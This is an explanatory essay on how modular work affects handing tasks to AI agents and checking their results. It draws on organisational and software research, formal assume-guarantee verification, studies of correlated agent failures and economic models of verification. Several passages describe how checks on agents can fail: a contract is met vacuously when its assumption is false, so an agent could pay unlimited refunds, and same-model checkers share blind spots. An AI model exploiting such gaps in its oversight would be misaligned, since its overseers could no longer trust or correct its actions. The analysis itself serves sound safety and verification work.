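# Modular work and the safe delegation of tasks to AI agents

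## What is modular work, and what exactly is being claimed?

Modular work is work divided into parts that people can do largely separately and then fit together. The idea comes from engineering and the study of organisations, and it has become relevant to AI now that companies hand whole jobs to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code, to work through many steps towards a goal someone has set. Agents do some jobs well and others badly, and some of their results are much easier to check than others. One possible explanation is that these differences depend on how people had already organised the work. Jobs already divided into separable parts may be easier to hand over to agents and to check, while jobs whose parts depend heavily on one another may be harder to hand over and to check. This explanation combines several claims,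 and no single study tests them all.

### Modules, interfaces, specifications and coupling

A couple planning a wedding can leave the cake to a baker. They agree on the number of portions, the delivery time and the size of the table, and the baker chooses the recipe. The cake is a *module*, a part of the job whose elements depend heavily on each other and little on anything outside it. The delivery time and table size belong to the *interface*, the agreed point where two modules meet, which sets out what each must provide to the other. The written order (eighty portions, no nuts) is a *specification*, a statement of what the work must do or satisfy.

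The seating plan is hard to divide. Moving one aunt means moving the cousin she does not speak to, and two people who each took half the guests would have to confer about nearly every chair. *Coupling* is the degree to which a change in one part forces changes in others. It is high within the seating plan and low between the plan and the cake.

Some dependence remains, though. If the marquee gets hot in the afternoon, the buttercream will melt, and the order form doesn't mention heat. A link like this, which exists but appears in no interface or specification, is a *latent dependency*. Langlois (1999) describes modularity as breaking a system into discrete pieces that communicate only through standardised interfaces. Even the cake falls slightly short of that standard, as does most real work.

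An AI agent needs more detailed instructions than a baker taking an order. According to *Work Agents* (2026), a task for an agent specifies an objective, constraints, resources, permissions and the conditions under which it counts as complete.

### Two watchmakers and an index

The classic argument for dividing work this way is Simon's (1962) parable of two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, in *The Architecture of Complexity*. Their watches had about 1,000 parts each. Whenever the telephone rang, Tempus's unfinished watch fell to pieces and he had to start again from single parts. Hora built stable subassemblies of ten parts, joined ten of those into a larger subassembly, and joined ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he was interrupted, he lost only the subassembly he was working on.

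Simon assumed a one in a hundred chance of interruption each time either man adds a part. Tempus then gets through all 1,000 parts undisturbed about 44 times in a million attempts (0.99 to the power 1,000), and he loses about 100 parts' worth of work each time he fails. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch, but he finishes nine out of ten at the first try and loses only about five parts' worth of work when he fails. Simon estimated that Tempus needs about four thousand times as long as Hora to finish a watch.

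That ratio depends heavily on the interruption rate. A stricter count, which includes every part either man puts in place, gives a ratio of about 2,000 when the chance of interruption is one in a hundred, but only about 1.5 when it is one in a thousand. So the parable strongly supports dividing work when the worker often fails partway, but only weakly when failures are rare.

Few real systems separate into parts as cleanly as Hora's watches. Simon called the usual case *nearly decomposable*, meaning that the links between parts are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with good insulation between rooms and poor insulation between the cubicles inside each room. Temperatures even out within a room in hours and across the building in days. Over the short run each room behaves almost independently of the others, and over the long run the others affect it only in aggregate. Simon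 thought departments in a firm work in much the same way.

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) considers how to divide a job, using a small program as its example. The program reads lines of text, makes new versions of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order. Parnas expected most programmers to divide it by the order of the steps, with one module each for reading, shifting, sorting and printing, and another to control them. Every programmer would then have to know exactly how the text was stored in memory. Parnas's alternative was to have a single module store the lines. Programmers writing the other modules could use it to get a given character without knowing how the lines were stored.

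Both versions work, and the finished programs could even be identical when run, but changing the storage format means altering every module under the first division and only one under the second. Parnas called his criterion *information hiding*, meaning that each module hides some design decision from the others. He also defined a module as "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram", which suits delegation because what one hands to an agent is a responsibility.

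Modular work still requires some shared decisions. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* distinguishes hidden modules, whose designers can decide freely, from visible ones, which embody "design rules" that everyone else must follow for the parts to work together. In the wedding example, somebody had to set the delivery time before the baker could ignore everything else.

### Measuring coupling

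Engineers measure coupling with a *dependency matrix*, a square table that lists the parts of a system down the side and again along the top. They mark a cell wherever the part in that row depends on the part in that column, meaning that a change to the column's part may force a change to the row's part. The parts can be components or tasks. *The Mirroring Hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) uses such tables for both in a review of whether ties between people match the technical dependencies in their work.

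These marks show only direct links. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures*, find the indirect ones by multiplying the matrix by itself. The square of the matrix shows links two steps long, the cube shows links three steps long, and so on. They add these matrices together, including the diagonal, because a change to a part affects the part itself. Every cell with a positive number counts as filled. The *propagation cost* is the number of filled cells divided by N², where N is the number of parts. It is the average fraction of the system that a change to one part could reach.

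Suppose a job has six tasks in two groups, A, B and C in one and D, E and F in the other. Within each group every task depends on the other two, and nothing connects the groups. Each group fills its own block of nine cells, which makes 18 of 36, a propagation cost of 50%. Now let A depend on D. That adds one direct link to the twelve already there. But B and C depend on A, and D depends on E and F, so every task in the first group now depends on every task in the second. The matrix looks like this, with ■ for the diagonal, x for a direct dependency and o for an indirect one:

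| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ■ | x | x | x | o | o |
| B | x | ■ | x | o | o | o |
| C | x | x | ■ | o | o | o |
| D | | | | ■ | x | x |
| E | | | | x | ■ | x |
| F | | | | x | x | ■ |

That is 27 of 36 cells, or 75%. If any task in the second group also comes to depend on any task in the first, the remaining nine cells fill and the share rises to 100%. These two links turn two separate jobs into one, in which a change to any task may affect all the others.

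Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak (2014) warn in *Hidden Structure* that unconnected groups in the same matrix may confound the measure's results. The 50% above, for example, reflects only the presence of two equal groups. Either group alone would score 100%, and ten such groups together would score 10%. The measure also ignores the strength of links. Simon's building would score 100% because a little heat gets through every wall, even though it is his model of a nearly decomposable system.

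Across the software that MacCormack and colleagues examined, propagation cost ranged from about 7% to 54%. The pattern of links mattered more than their number. Of two comparable spreadsheet programs, the one with the lower density of direct dependencies (1.4% of cells, against 1.6%) had the higher propagation cost (54%, against 24%). Baldwin and colleagues compared two large programs that scored about the same on a standard measure of direct coupling. In one, a third of the files all depended on one another, directly or indirectly, while the largest such group in the other held 3.5% of the files. They also found that the files in these central groups were often spread across different modules, so a tidy set of folders is poor evidence that the work inside them is modular.

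In 1967 the organisation theorist James Thompson distinguished three kinds of interdependence, which *Harder than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) applies to the work of AI agents. Interdependence is *pooled* when people work largely separately towards a common result, *sequential* when one activity's output is another's input, and *reciprocal* when each activity's output feeds into the others, so that everyone must keep adjusting. The two groups of tasks above show pooled interdependence at 18 cells, sequential at 27 and reciprocal at 36.

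Thompson treated the kinds of interdependence as cumulative, with reciprocal work containing the other two, so each kind demands more of people than the last. Sequential work needs well-managed hand-offs, while reciprocal work needs people to adjust to one another continuously. For example, when four components must fit into one limited space, enlarging one leaves less room for the others, and the designers have to keep revising until everything fits. Modular work still contains reciprocal interdependence, but keeps it inside the modules.

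### What modular work is not

Modular work is often also routine, short, well specified or easy to test, so these properties are easy to confuse with modularity. Some definitions combine them. For example, a 1970 textbook that Parnas quotes includes independent testing of each module in its account of modular programming.

Whether a task is modular does not depend on how routine or long it is. Giving a standard dose of medicine is routine, but as Barres and colleagues point out, a nurse cannot do it until a physician has ordered the dose and a pharmacist has checked it. Solving a hard engineering problem from a complete specification is not routine, but it may depend on nobody else. Working out an employee's service date after a merger is a short, trivial calculation, but the answer may depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant and some former employees, and these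 sources may conflict. Assembling Hora's watch is modular throughout, although it is a long task involving 1,000 parts.

Parnas's index program shows that a well-specified design need not be modular. Under the step-by-step division, the programmers had to specify every interface before they could start, yet one change in storage still required changes to every module. Specifying more can also do harm. Parnas criticized his own preferred design because it fixed the order of the shifted lines, which the other modules did not need, and so ruled out some simpler programs.

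Testing is the hardest to distinguish from modularity, but another of Simon's examples shows the difference. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each. A burglar who can only try full combinations would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500. The dials are equally separate in both safes, since the right setting of one never depends on another, but only the defective lock lets the burglar check them one at a time. Similarly, a designer can draw a logo without touching anything else in the company, but no test will settle whether it is compelling. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses logo design as an example of a highly subjective task that needs repeated human feedback. Conversely, a test oracle (anything that can determine whether an output is correct, such as a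 reference program) may catch errors in work whose parts are heavily interdependent.

This confusion affects the evidence. Barres and colleagues used a language model to classify 522 prominent AI benchmarks from the papers describing them, and found only 19 that claimed to include interdependence between tasks. Two benchmarks built from real professional work, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, give the agent its materials at the start and have it work alone. High scores on them are good evidence that agents can do difficult work that someone has already separated and packaged. They cannot show whether agents do worse on unpackaged work, because the benchmarks contain none. Nor do they show that the work is internally simple. A freelance project may have many interdependent parts and still be a module from the client's point of view, because the coupling that matters for delegation is across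 the boundary where the work changes hands.

### Four claims

The proposal that prior division predicts safe delegation contains four claims, and any of them could be false while the others held.

*Modular work is easier to delegate to agents.* Delegation means handing work to someone or something else, which then decides how to do it. The rubric in *The Delegation Divide* (2026) separates step-by-step assistance to a person from partial delegation, where a person must still do an essential step or correct the result, and from full delegation of the whole task to the standard of a competent worker. The claim is that, given two jobs of equal difficulty and length, agents will reach a higher degree of delegation on the loosely coupled one. The claim would be false if agents did just as well on the tightly coupled one. That is conceivable, since an agent that can take in an entire project at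 once and seldom fails partway may gain little from modules like Hora's subassemblies.

*Modular work is easier to check.* Checking means finding out whether delivered work is acceptable. If a module has few links to the rest of the system, a reviewer should be able to judge it without studying the rest. Latent dependencies are the obvious threat to this claim, because work can meet its specification and still fail, as when a cake matches the order but melts. If modularity made work easier to delegate but no easier to check, agents could take over jobs faster than anyone could check the results. That is probably the worst combination of true and false among the four claims.

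*The division must exist beforehand.* This may not be true, since whoever delegates a job might be able to divide it on the spot. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes "contract-first decomposition", which *DelegateEval* (2026) summarises as repeatedly splitting a task until automated tests, formal proofs or some other method can establish that each piece is complete. If this works on jobs that nobody had divided before, an existing division saves effort but isn't necessary. There is some reason to doubt that it works, because splitting work until each piece can be checked is different from splitting it where the dependencies are weak. Parnas's step-by-step division produced small pieces that a programmer could thoroughly understand, but they were still coupled.

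*Modularity largely determines whether an agent can safely do a job.* This is by far the strongest claim. If it is right, people can judge whether a job is safe to delegate by knowing little more than how tightly coupled it is. The weaker view treats coupling as one trait among several, along with how easily people can undo a mistake, how much sensitive context the job requires and how far its quality is a matter of taste. Testing which view is right requires comparing jobs that differ in coupling but are alike in the other traits. If modular jobs came out ahead only because they also tend to be shorter and to have better tests, a manager choosing work for an agent would do better to look for short jobs with good tests, whether or not they were modular.

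## Why should modular work be easier to hand over and to check?

Modular work should be easier to delegate because the delegate needs to know less. A wedding baker can ignore the band, the speeches and the seating, but anyone who takes over half the seating plan has to keep up with the other half. If the delegate is an AI agent, somebody must put everything it needs to know in its instructions or give it a way to find out. A good interface keeps the necessary information short and stable. The couple can replace the band without telling the baker, and the baker can change the recipe on the last day without telling anyone.

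Modular work is also easier to check, for the same reason. The couple can judge the cake against the order and the table, and if it is bad, they can send it back without affecting anything else. But they can't judge half a seating plan until they have seen the other half, and correcting one half may spoil the other.

Both steps assume that there are no latent dependencies between the part and the rest.

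### Counting the checks

Suppose a job has four parts, and each part must handle ten different cases. If no part affects any other, a checker can test each part separately, which takes 40 checks. If any part may affect any other, a case that works alone may fail when combined with cases from other parts, so the checker has to test all 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 combinations. If only one pair of parts interacts, that pair needs 100 checks and the other two parts need 20 between them, which makes 120.

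A system of n parts with k cases each needs n × k checks if the parts are independent and k to the power n if they are fully coupled. With ten cases per part, adding a fifth part means ten more checks if the parts are independent, but raises the total from 10,000 to 100,000 if they are fully coupled. When only some parts interact, the largest interacting group accounts for nearly all the checks. The same arithmetic applies to Simon's example of a safe, where the burglar has fewer combinations to try once he can test the dials one at a time.

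The 10,000 is a worst case. If every pair of parts interacts but no effect needs three parts at once, the checker can test just 600 cases, 100 for each of the six pairs. Few people test everything anyway. The count shows how fast the burden of checking grows with coupling, but it is a poor guide to how many tests a sensible reviewer would run.

It also depends on the checker knowing which parts interact. If she believes that all four are independent but is wrong about one pair, her 40 checks can all pass without covering any of that pair's 100 joint cases. She couldn't detect the mistake from her results. She would have to test the parts together, which is the work she was hoping to avoid. She can therefore safely skip that work only if somebody has already learned which parts depend on each other. This is a reason to expect a division of work that has been used often and for a long time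 to be safer to rely on than a new one.

### Proving things about the whole from its parts

Computer scientists have made this argument precise. A *model checker* is a program that searches every state a system can reach for one that breaks a stated requirement. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of parts running side by side, so even checkers that have handled systems with 10^120 states eventually fail on larger ones. *Compositional Reasoning in Model Checking* (Berezin, Campos and Clarke, 1998) describes several ways to check the parts separately and draw conclusions about the whole.

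Simply testing each part by itself rarely works. As Grumberg (2017) explains in a set of lecture slides, designers usually build a component to meet its requirements in particular surroundings. An oven fails every test that leaves out the electricity. *Assume-guarantee reasoning* deals with this by writing the surroundings down. The notation ⟨g⟩ M ⟨f⟩ means that any system which contains the part M and satisfies g will also satisfy f. Here g is the assumption and f is the guarantee. The simplest rule combines two such statements:

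If ⟨true⟩ M′ ⟨g⟩ and ⟨g⟩ M ⟨f⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M ‖ M′ ⟨f⟩.

"True" means that the statement needs no assumption, and M ‖ M′ means the two parts running together. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that issues refunds and gets the authorised limit from a policy service. One check establishes that the service always supplies valid limits. Another establishes that the agent, given valid limits, never exceeds them. Together, the checks show that the combined system never pays out too much, although each check covered only one part.

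Parts that depend on each other need more care, because two assumptions that rest only on each other prove nothing. Berezin and colleagues give a longer rule that starts from something one part does unconditionally. In the refunds example, the first step might be that the agent always sends a genuine order number, whatever it receives. The second is that the service returns the right limit when given genuine order numbers, and the third is that the agent stays within the limit when given the right one. Together, these steps show that the agent stays within the right limit when the two parts are combined. Two-way dependence can therefore be checked in pieces, provided that somebody can find a starting point that doesn't depend on the other side.

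Modularity can greatly reduce the work of checking a system. Berezin and colleagues describe a processor in which one unit fetches instructions and another carries them out. To check the first unit, they replaced the second with a much smaller stand-in that behaved the same way at the interface between them, which left only 196 reachable states. This worked because the second unit interprets many different instructions but uses memory in only a few basic patterns, so little of its internal complexity was visible at the interface.

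The stand-in is valid only if the two units communicate solely through the listed signals. More generally, the proofs rely on a property of the formal model, that connecting a part to a neighbour can only remove possible behaviours. The model of the refund agent on its own already allows for every message the outside world might send, and connecting a real policy service narrows the possibilities. A latent dependency breaks this property by adding behaviours. The heat in the marquee can melt the cake, which the baker's description didn't include. Similarly, if a third program edits the order records the agent reads and the model doesn't include those edits, the proofs remain mathematically correct but describe a different system from the one in use.

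A false assumption does similar damage. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) defines a valid component as one for which the assumption implies the guarantee. An implication counts as true whenever its first half is false. So if an agent's contract assumes that the policy service is running, the agent can refund any sum while the service is down and still meet its contract. Anyone who accepts a module because it meets its contract should also check what it does when the modules it relies on don't meet theirs.

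Conclusions that hold for one arrangement of modules can also fail for another. Berezin and colleagues report that David Long used assume-guarantee reasoning on Futurebus+, a standard that includes rules for keeping several processors' copies of the same data consistent. He found that some specifications held when the system had a single bus (the channel that connects the components) but failed when it had several. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which applies such methods to AI agents, finds that reusing proofs about modules saves repeated work, but that some checks still depend on the particular combination of modules.

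Writing the assumptions is hard. Berezin and colleagues say that the user must supply them, and that the more powerful methods usually need an expert and a lot of manual effort. Some of the effort of checking therefore moves into describing the interface. If people have already agreed on an interface and used it for years, they have done much of that work. Otherwise, the person delegating the task must do it or risk premature modularisation, which means dividing the work before its real dependencies are known.

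### Parts that work and wholes that fail

The system-safety objection is that dangerous failures often happen when every part is working correctly. Suppose the caterer's ovens and the band's amplifiers may each draw up to ten amps, and both stay within that limit, but the marquee's supply can deliver only sixteen in total. During the first dance the caterer warms the desserts, the power goes out, and a guest falls down the unlit steps. The ovens, the amplifiers and the safety switch that cut the supply all worked. An inspector who tested each item against its specification would have passed them all, and better ovens would not have helped. Safety here depends on how the parts are combined, so checking them individually cannot establish it.

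A clause about total current in both contracts would have prevented the accident, but somebody would have had to think of it. Designers tend to deal with the interactions they foresee, so the accidents that still happen come disproportionately from interactions nobody foresaw. Modularity may make this worse, because it lets the caterer ignore the band, which is convenient but also makes the caterer unlikely to notice the problem. When every part passes its checks, people then become confident about interactions they have not checked.

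AI agents can share a language model, which is less visible than a shared power supply. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another, and scored both against fixed rules. In 6,000 of these tasks the two agents ran on the same language model, and one failed 39% of the time and the other 37%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on about 15% of tasks, but both failed on 36%. In a hand-off, a bad output from the first agent may cause the second to fail. But the agents also tended to fail together when they received the task separately and never saw each other's output. No interface between those agents would have shown a link, because nothing passed between them.

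When both agents ran on the same model, they both failed on 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. Replacing one agent with another company's model lowered that to 79%, which is still high, perhaps because some tasks are hard for any model. Unlike the ovens and the amplifiers, these agents failed individually, so the experiment is mainly evidence about checking. A second agent running on the same model adds little as a check on the first.

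Knowing how reliable each part is also isn't enough to predict how reliable the whole will be, because that depends on whether the parts tend to fail together. Suppose a job needs four agents to succeed, and each succeeds 75% of the time. If their failures are independent, the job succeeds 32% of the time. If they always fail together, it succeeds 75% of the time, and if exactly one fails each time, it never succeeds. Bhardwaj and colleagues narrowed this range by measuring how often agents succeeded on the same tasks. In their data on four agents, the results for single agents and pairs put the rate at which all four succeeded between 51% and 56%, and the results for threes put it between 52.7% and 53.4%. The observed rate was 53.3%. This is mildly encouraging, since testing pairs takes much less work than testing every combination. But they had only 717 tasks, and after allowing for sampling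 error, they could guarantee a success rate of only 25% from the pairs and 41% with the threes.

The main reply to the objection is that interfaces can also stop failures from spreading. If the band has its own circuit and breaker, the amplifiers may go silent but the lights stay on, and the electrician who fits the breaker doesn't need to foresee why the band will draw too much current. *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2021) describes tolerance of errors made elsewhere as one way a modular organisation reduces the need for coordination. For an AI agent, a spending limit or read-only access to a database can limit the damage in the same way.

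Containment still requires somebody to think of the ways trouble could spread, since a circuit breaker, for example, does not stop heat from spreading. But there are far fewer of these than there are things that could go wrong. The objection does refute the idea that a system is safe because every part has passed its tests. It is weaker against the claim that modular work is easier to check than tightly coupled work, because tightly coupled work can have unforeseen interactions as well as all the foreseen ones. It would count against modular work in particular if dividing a job hid interactions that someone working on the whole would have noticed, which seems likely where nobody is responsible for looking at the whole.

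### Three economic models

Firms and workers decide what to hand over based on more than whether the work is easy to delegate and check in principle. Three economic models address that choice, and only one explicitly includes coupling.

Agrawal and colleagues consider a retailer that makes two decisions, what to recommend to a customer and what to stock. Getting the recommendation right is worth α. Stocking whatever the firm recommends is worth γ. Doing both is worth β, which is larger than α and γ together. The firm's degree of modularity, m, runs from 0 to 1, and its return is

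R = m(α × *right* + γ × *matched*) + (1 − m)(β × *right* × *matched*),

where *right* and *matched* each equal 1 if the firm achieves them and 0 if it doesn't. A fully modular firm earns something from either success alone. A fully interdependent one earns nothing unless it achieves both.

Without AI, the firm recommends its most popular product to everyone. This recommendation is right with probability ρ, and the stock always matches it because the person stocking the shelves knows what to expect. AI makes every recommendation right, but the recommendations now vary in ways the stocker can't predict. Without communication, the stocker's best option is to keep stocking the popular product, which matches the recommendation only with probability ρ. The gain from AI is then m(1 − ρ)(α − γ). It is positive only if α exceeds γ, grows with modularity, and is zero when m is zero.

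Communication reverses the result. If the recommender can send a message, at cost c, whenever the recommendation departs from the usual one, the firm gets both decisions right every time, and the interdependent firm collects the larger prize. With the illustrative values α = 4, γ = 2, β = 8, ρ = ½ and c = 1, the average returns are:

| | Fully modular firm | Fully interdependent firm |
|---|---|---|
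| No AI | 4 | 4 |
| AI without communication | 5 | 4 |
| AI with communication | 5.5 | 7.5 |

So modular firms have more reason to adopt AI when coordination is poor, and interdependent firms have more reason when it is easy. This challenges the claim that modular work is easier to delegate, since AI agents may make coordination easier. The published version, *Artificial intelligence adoption and system-wide change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2024), states the result in terms of how interdependent decisions are.

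The model has only two decisions, reduces coupling to a single number, and assumes that the AI is always right, so it doesn't include checking. That last assumption makes the interdependent firm look better than it should. If communication is good but the AI makes a wrong recommendation, the modular firm in the table loses 4 and the interdependent firm loses 8, so checking is worth more to the interdependent firm.

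Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give every task two costs. The cost of automating it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it is the reviewer's wage, multiplied by the time a mistake takes to show, divided by the reviewer's experience. A compiler catches some coding errors within milliseconds, while a bad venture investment may take years to show. This delay matters even if the reviewer spends only an hour reading, because somebody remains responsible for the undetected error throughout. Hiring a more experienced reviewer may not lower the cost of verification if wages rise faster than experience.

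In Catalini and colleagues' model, a task is safe to automate when an AI agent can do it for less than a person's wage and a person can verify it within the budget for checking. A task that meets only the first condition falls into what they call the runaway risk zone, where firms have reason to deploy agents whose work they can't afford to check. Modular work would fall into this zone if dividing it made it easier to delegate but no easier to check. Catalini and colleagues also argue that a task doesn't need a full specification as long as people can verify the result. For example, a mathematician can accept a proof even if they couldn't have said beforehand how it should go.

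The core model has no term that links one task to another, but coupling can still matter through the wait for feedback. If a fault shows only after all the parts are together, as with the buttercream in the afternoon heat, the wait is longer and verification costs more. On this reading, modularity helps because it lets people discover mistakes sooner. But it can also take years to find out whether a self-contained investment was sound, so a manager using the model would ask how soon errors show before asking how the work is divided. The model also includes a penalty for using AI to check AI, because both may share the same blind spots. Catalini and colleagues assume that this penalty is large and do not estimate it. The experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues at least supports the direction of the effect.

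In the third model, from *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), a single worker decides how much of a task to delegate and how hard to check the result, and redoes the task by hand after detecting an error. The worker's payoff changes linearly with the share delegated, so the best choice is almost always to delegate everything or nothing. A tiny difference in checking ability can therefore switch the best choice from one to the other.

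With their default numbers, the worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand, and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. A fairly efficient worker (0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1) does the job by hand when checking ability is below about 0.25, the level at which full effort would catch one AI error in three. Just above 0.25, the worker delegates everything, makes a moderate effort to check, catches about a fifth of the AI's errors, and succeeds 71% of the time. For the worker, the saved effort makes up for the extra failures, but the employer is worse off. The success rate returns to 75% only when checking ability reaches about 0.40.

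A better AI can also lead to worse results. If the AI's own success rate rises from 65% to 70%, an equally efficient worker who is poor at checking switches from working by hand to delegating without checking, and success falls from 75% to 70%. Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays. The AI alone was right on 14, while the clinician was right on 17 alone and on 15 with the AI's help. That difference of two X-rays is far too small to confirm the model.

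Huang and colleagues' model covers one worker and one task, so it leaves out coupling. Neither of the other two models includes the effect of an AI's mistake in one task on the next. A model would need this to describe an AI chain, in which a person checks only the last of several AI steps. Huang and colleagues also treat checking ability as a trait of the worker, although it presumably depends on the work as well. If modular work makes errors easier to spot, it has the same effect as raising the worker's checking ability, and a small increase may lower the success rate. In the example, an increase from 0.2 to 0.3 would lead the worker to delegate, and the success rate would fall from 75% to 72%. Modularity could therefore make work easier to check and still lower its quality, unless the employer also decided how much checking the worker must do.

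## Do organisations hand work over along its technical boundaries?

Companies were deciding which work to outsource long before AI agents existed, and researchers have often compared those decisions with the work's technical structure. Much of this research tests the *mirroring hypothesis*, the idea that ties between people match the technical dependencies in what they make.

Colfer and Baldwin illustrate the hypothesis with three people who each have one task. Bob's task depends on Alice's, and Carol's is unrelated to both. If the hypothesis is right, Alice and Bob will have some tie that lets them coordinate, and Carol will have no such tie to either of them. A tie can be a habit of talking, a shared workplace or a common employer. People in the same firm often work near each other and talk more, so researchers often use one kind of tie to stand for the others.

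A common employer is the most important tie for delegation. If mirroring extends to firm boundaries, companies will keep tightly coupled tasks in-house and buy loosely coupled parts from outside.

The mirroring hypothesis makes a descriptive claim, that organisational ties usually follow technical dependencies, and a normative claim, that they should, because organisations built this way perform better. The argument for both is that mirroring saves attention. People whose tasks affect each other keep running into shared problems, and they can solve them faster if they talk easily and have a common boss to settle disputes. But the descriptive claim could be true and the normative one false, if most firms mirror out of habit and perform worse as a result. Evidence that companies outsource modular parts shows what managers choose, but not whether the choice turns out well.

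### Which causes which?

James Thompson and Melvin Conway arrived at the hypothesis separately, in 1967 and 1968, with opposite causes in mind. Thompson started from the work, arguing that managers should identify which tasks depend on each other most, put the people doing them in one group, and then cluster the groups in the same way.

Conway argued that two components rarely work together by luck, so their designers must have agreed on an interface, which requires communication. Designers who never talk will produce parts with no working link, although the parts may have a hidden dependency that breaks the system later. Conway concluded that organisations are "constrained to produce designs which are copies of the communication structures" they already have. Programmers call this *Conway's law*.

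Both accounts predict that engineers who talk a lot will also build parts that depend on each other. A researcher who finds this correlation can't tell from it whether the dependencies led the engineers to talk or the talking led to the dependencies. Competition could also produce the correlation, by driving out firms whose structure doesn't suit their product.

If Thompson is right, some work is already modular when managers hand it over, but if Conway is right, handing work over may make it modular. For example, a caterer who has never seen the venue's kitchen will plan a menu that doesn't need one. An outside observer would see that the menu doesn't depend on the kitchen, and might wrongly conclude that the couple hired a caterer because the two were already separate.

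In several industries, the technology changed before the organisations did. Colfer and Baldwin found seven descriptive studies of whole industries, and in every one the industry broke up into more specialised firms after a more modular technology arrived. The computer industry did this after IBM introduced System/360, the first modular computer system. The bicycle industry became less specialised after Shimano introduced a superior integrated drive train. Demand for the separate parts disappeared, and the specialist firms left the market.

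Organisations also seem to produce designs that mirror their own structure, as Conway argued, but his word "constrained" is too strong. Inside firms, parts of a product that are supposed to be separate often become interdependent, because colleagues can easily share information and adjust to each other's work. Yet tight-knit teams of engineers at Black and Decker and Sony deliberately built modular product ranges from standard components, Black and Decker for its power tools and Sony for the Walkman.

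### What 142 studies found

In 2009, Colfer and Baldwin searched 19 journals and a computing database by keyword. They read 130 works in full and kept 103 studies with enough data to compare technical dependencies with ties between people. In 2015 they followed up references to newer work and added 39 more studies. They excluded experiments and simulations, so the review can't establish causation.

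Of the 142 studies, 74 were normative, examining how well organisations performed. The other 68 were descriptive, and Colfer and Baldwin judged whether each had found a strong match between ties and dependencies, a partial match or none:

| Subject of the descriptive studies | Studies | Mirrored | Partly mirrored | Not mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industries | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Work within firms | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
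| Buyers and suppliers | 17 | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Management of knowledge | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Alliances and consortia | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| *All studies of firms* | 50 | 35 (70%) | 11 (22%) | 4 (8%) |
| *Open collaborative projects* | 18 | 5 (28%) | 3 (17%) | 10 (56%) |

The studies of buyers and suppliers are the closest to delegation. In 13 of the 17, the modular components were the ones that companies outsourced. So firms usually do hand work over along its technical boundaries, with a fair number of exceptions. Three of the four studies of firms that found no mirroring were about software, so the pattern may not carry over to coding agents.

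The percentages are rougher than they look. Each study counts equally, whether it covers one company or a whole industry. Colfer and Baldwin say their classification was subjective, and Baldwin had helped develop the theory they were testing. Their search terms included "modularity" and "division of labor", which probably favoured work by researchers who already thought the two were connected.

### Why open projects look different

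Most of the open collaborative projects in the review produce open-source software, which anyone may read, copy and modify. Contributors are often volunteers who live in different countries and have never met. Colfer and Baldwin attribute the weak mirroring to digital tools that let people coordinate without the ties a firm provides.

Of the ten studies that found no mirroring, five described groups that formed briefly to work on the same problem. For example, developers of the operating system FreeBSD changed the same module on the same day from different parts of the world. In some programming contests, competitors could copy and alter each other's entries, and the winning program contained the intermingled work of dozens of people. Four other studies found that a project's main developers contributed to many modules, not just their own. Colfer and Baldwin considered the tenth study flawed.

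The 56% therefore overstates the case against mirroring. Members of the short-lived groups communicated intensively while they worked, so their ties matched the dependencies but didn't last. Colfer and Baldwin accept that this doesn't really contradict the hypothesis, which leaves four studies out of 18 that clearly count against it.

Some contributors do manage without talking. They read the current code, change it, run it and see what happens, and the next person starts from the result. This is called *stigmergy*, a term also used for the way social insects coordinate by changing their surroundings. Stigmergy requires work that is easy to understand, quick to test and easy to restore to an earlier version if a change does damage. People also need to be able to choose what to do without knowing what the others are about to do, as they can when contributions are small and separate. For larger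 components, open projects tend to rely on a small group of core developers who talk often, much as colleagues in a firm would.

### The same software from two kinds of organisation

MacCormack and colleagues used the contrast between firms and open projects as a natural experiment. For each of five kinds of software, they compared a product from a loosely organised group of contributors with a similar one from a small, tightly organised team. If software takes on the structure of the organisation that makes it, the loosely organised groups should produce more modular software. The researchers measured modularity by propagation cost, the average share of files that one change could reach.

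| Software | Loosely organised | Tightly organised | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash, 7.7% | MyBooks, 47.1% | 6.1 |
| Word processor | AbiWord, 8.3% | StarWriter, 41.8% | 5.1 |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric, 23.6% | StarCalc, 54.3% | 2.3 |
| Operating system | Linux, 7.2% | Solaris, 22.6% | 3.1 |
| Operating system | Linux (another version), 7.2% | XNU, 24.8% | 3.4 |
| Database | MySQL, 11.3% | Berkeley DB, 43.2% | 3.8 |

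MacCormack and colleagues describe the differences as reaching a factor of eight, which is roughly the gap between the highest and lowest figures in the table. Those figures belong to a spreadsheet and an operating system. Between two products that do the same job, the largest gap is about a factor of six, which is still large. The loosely organised group's product was more modular in all five kinds of software, which would happen only about 3% of the time if organisation made no difference.

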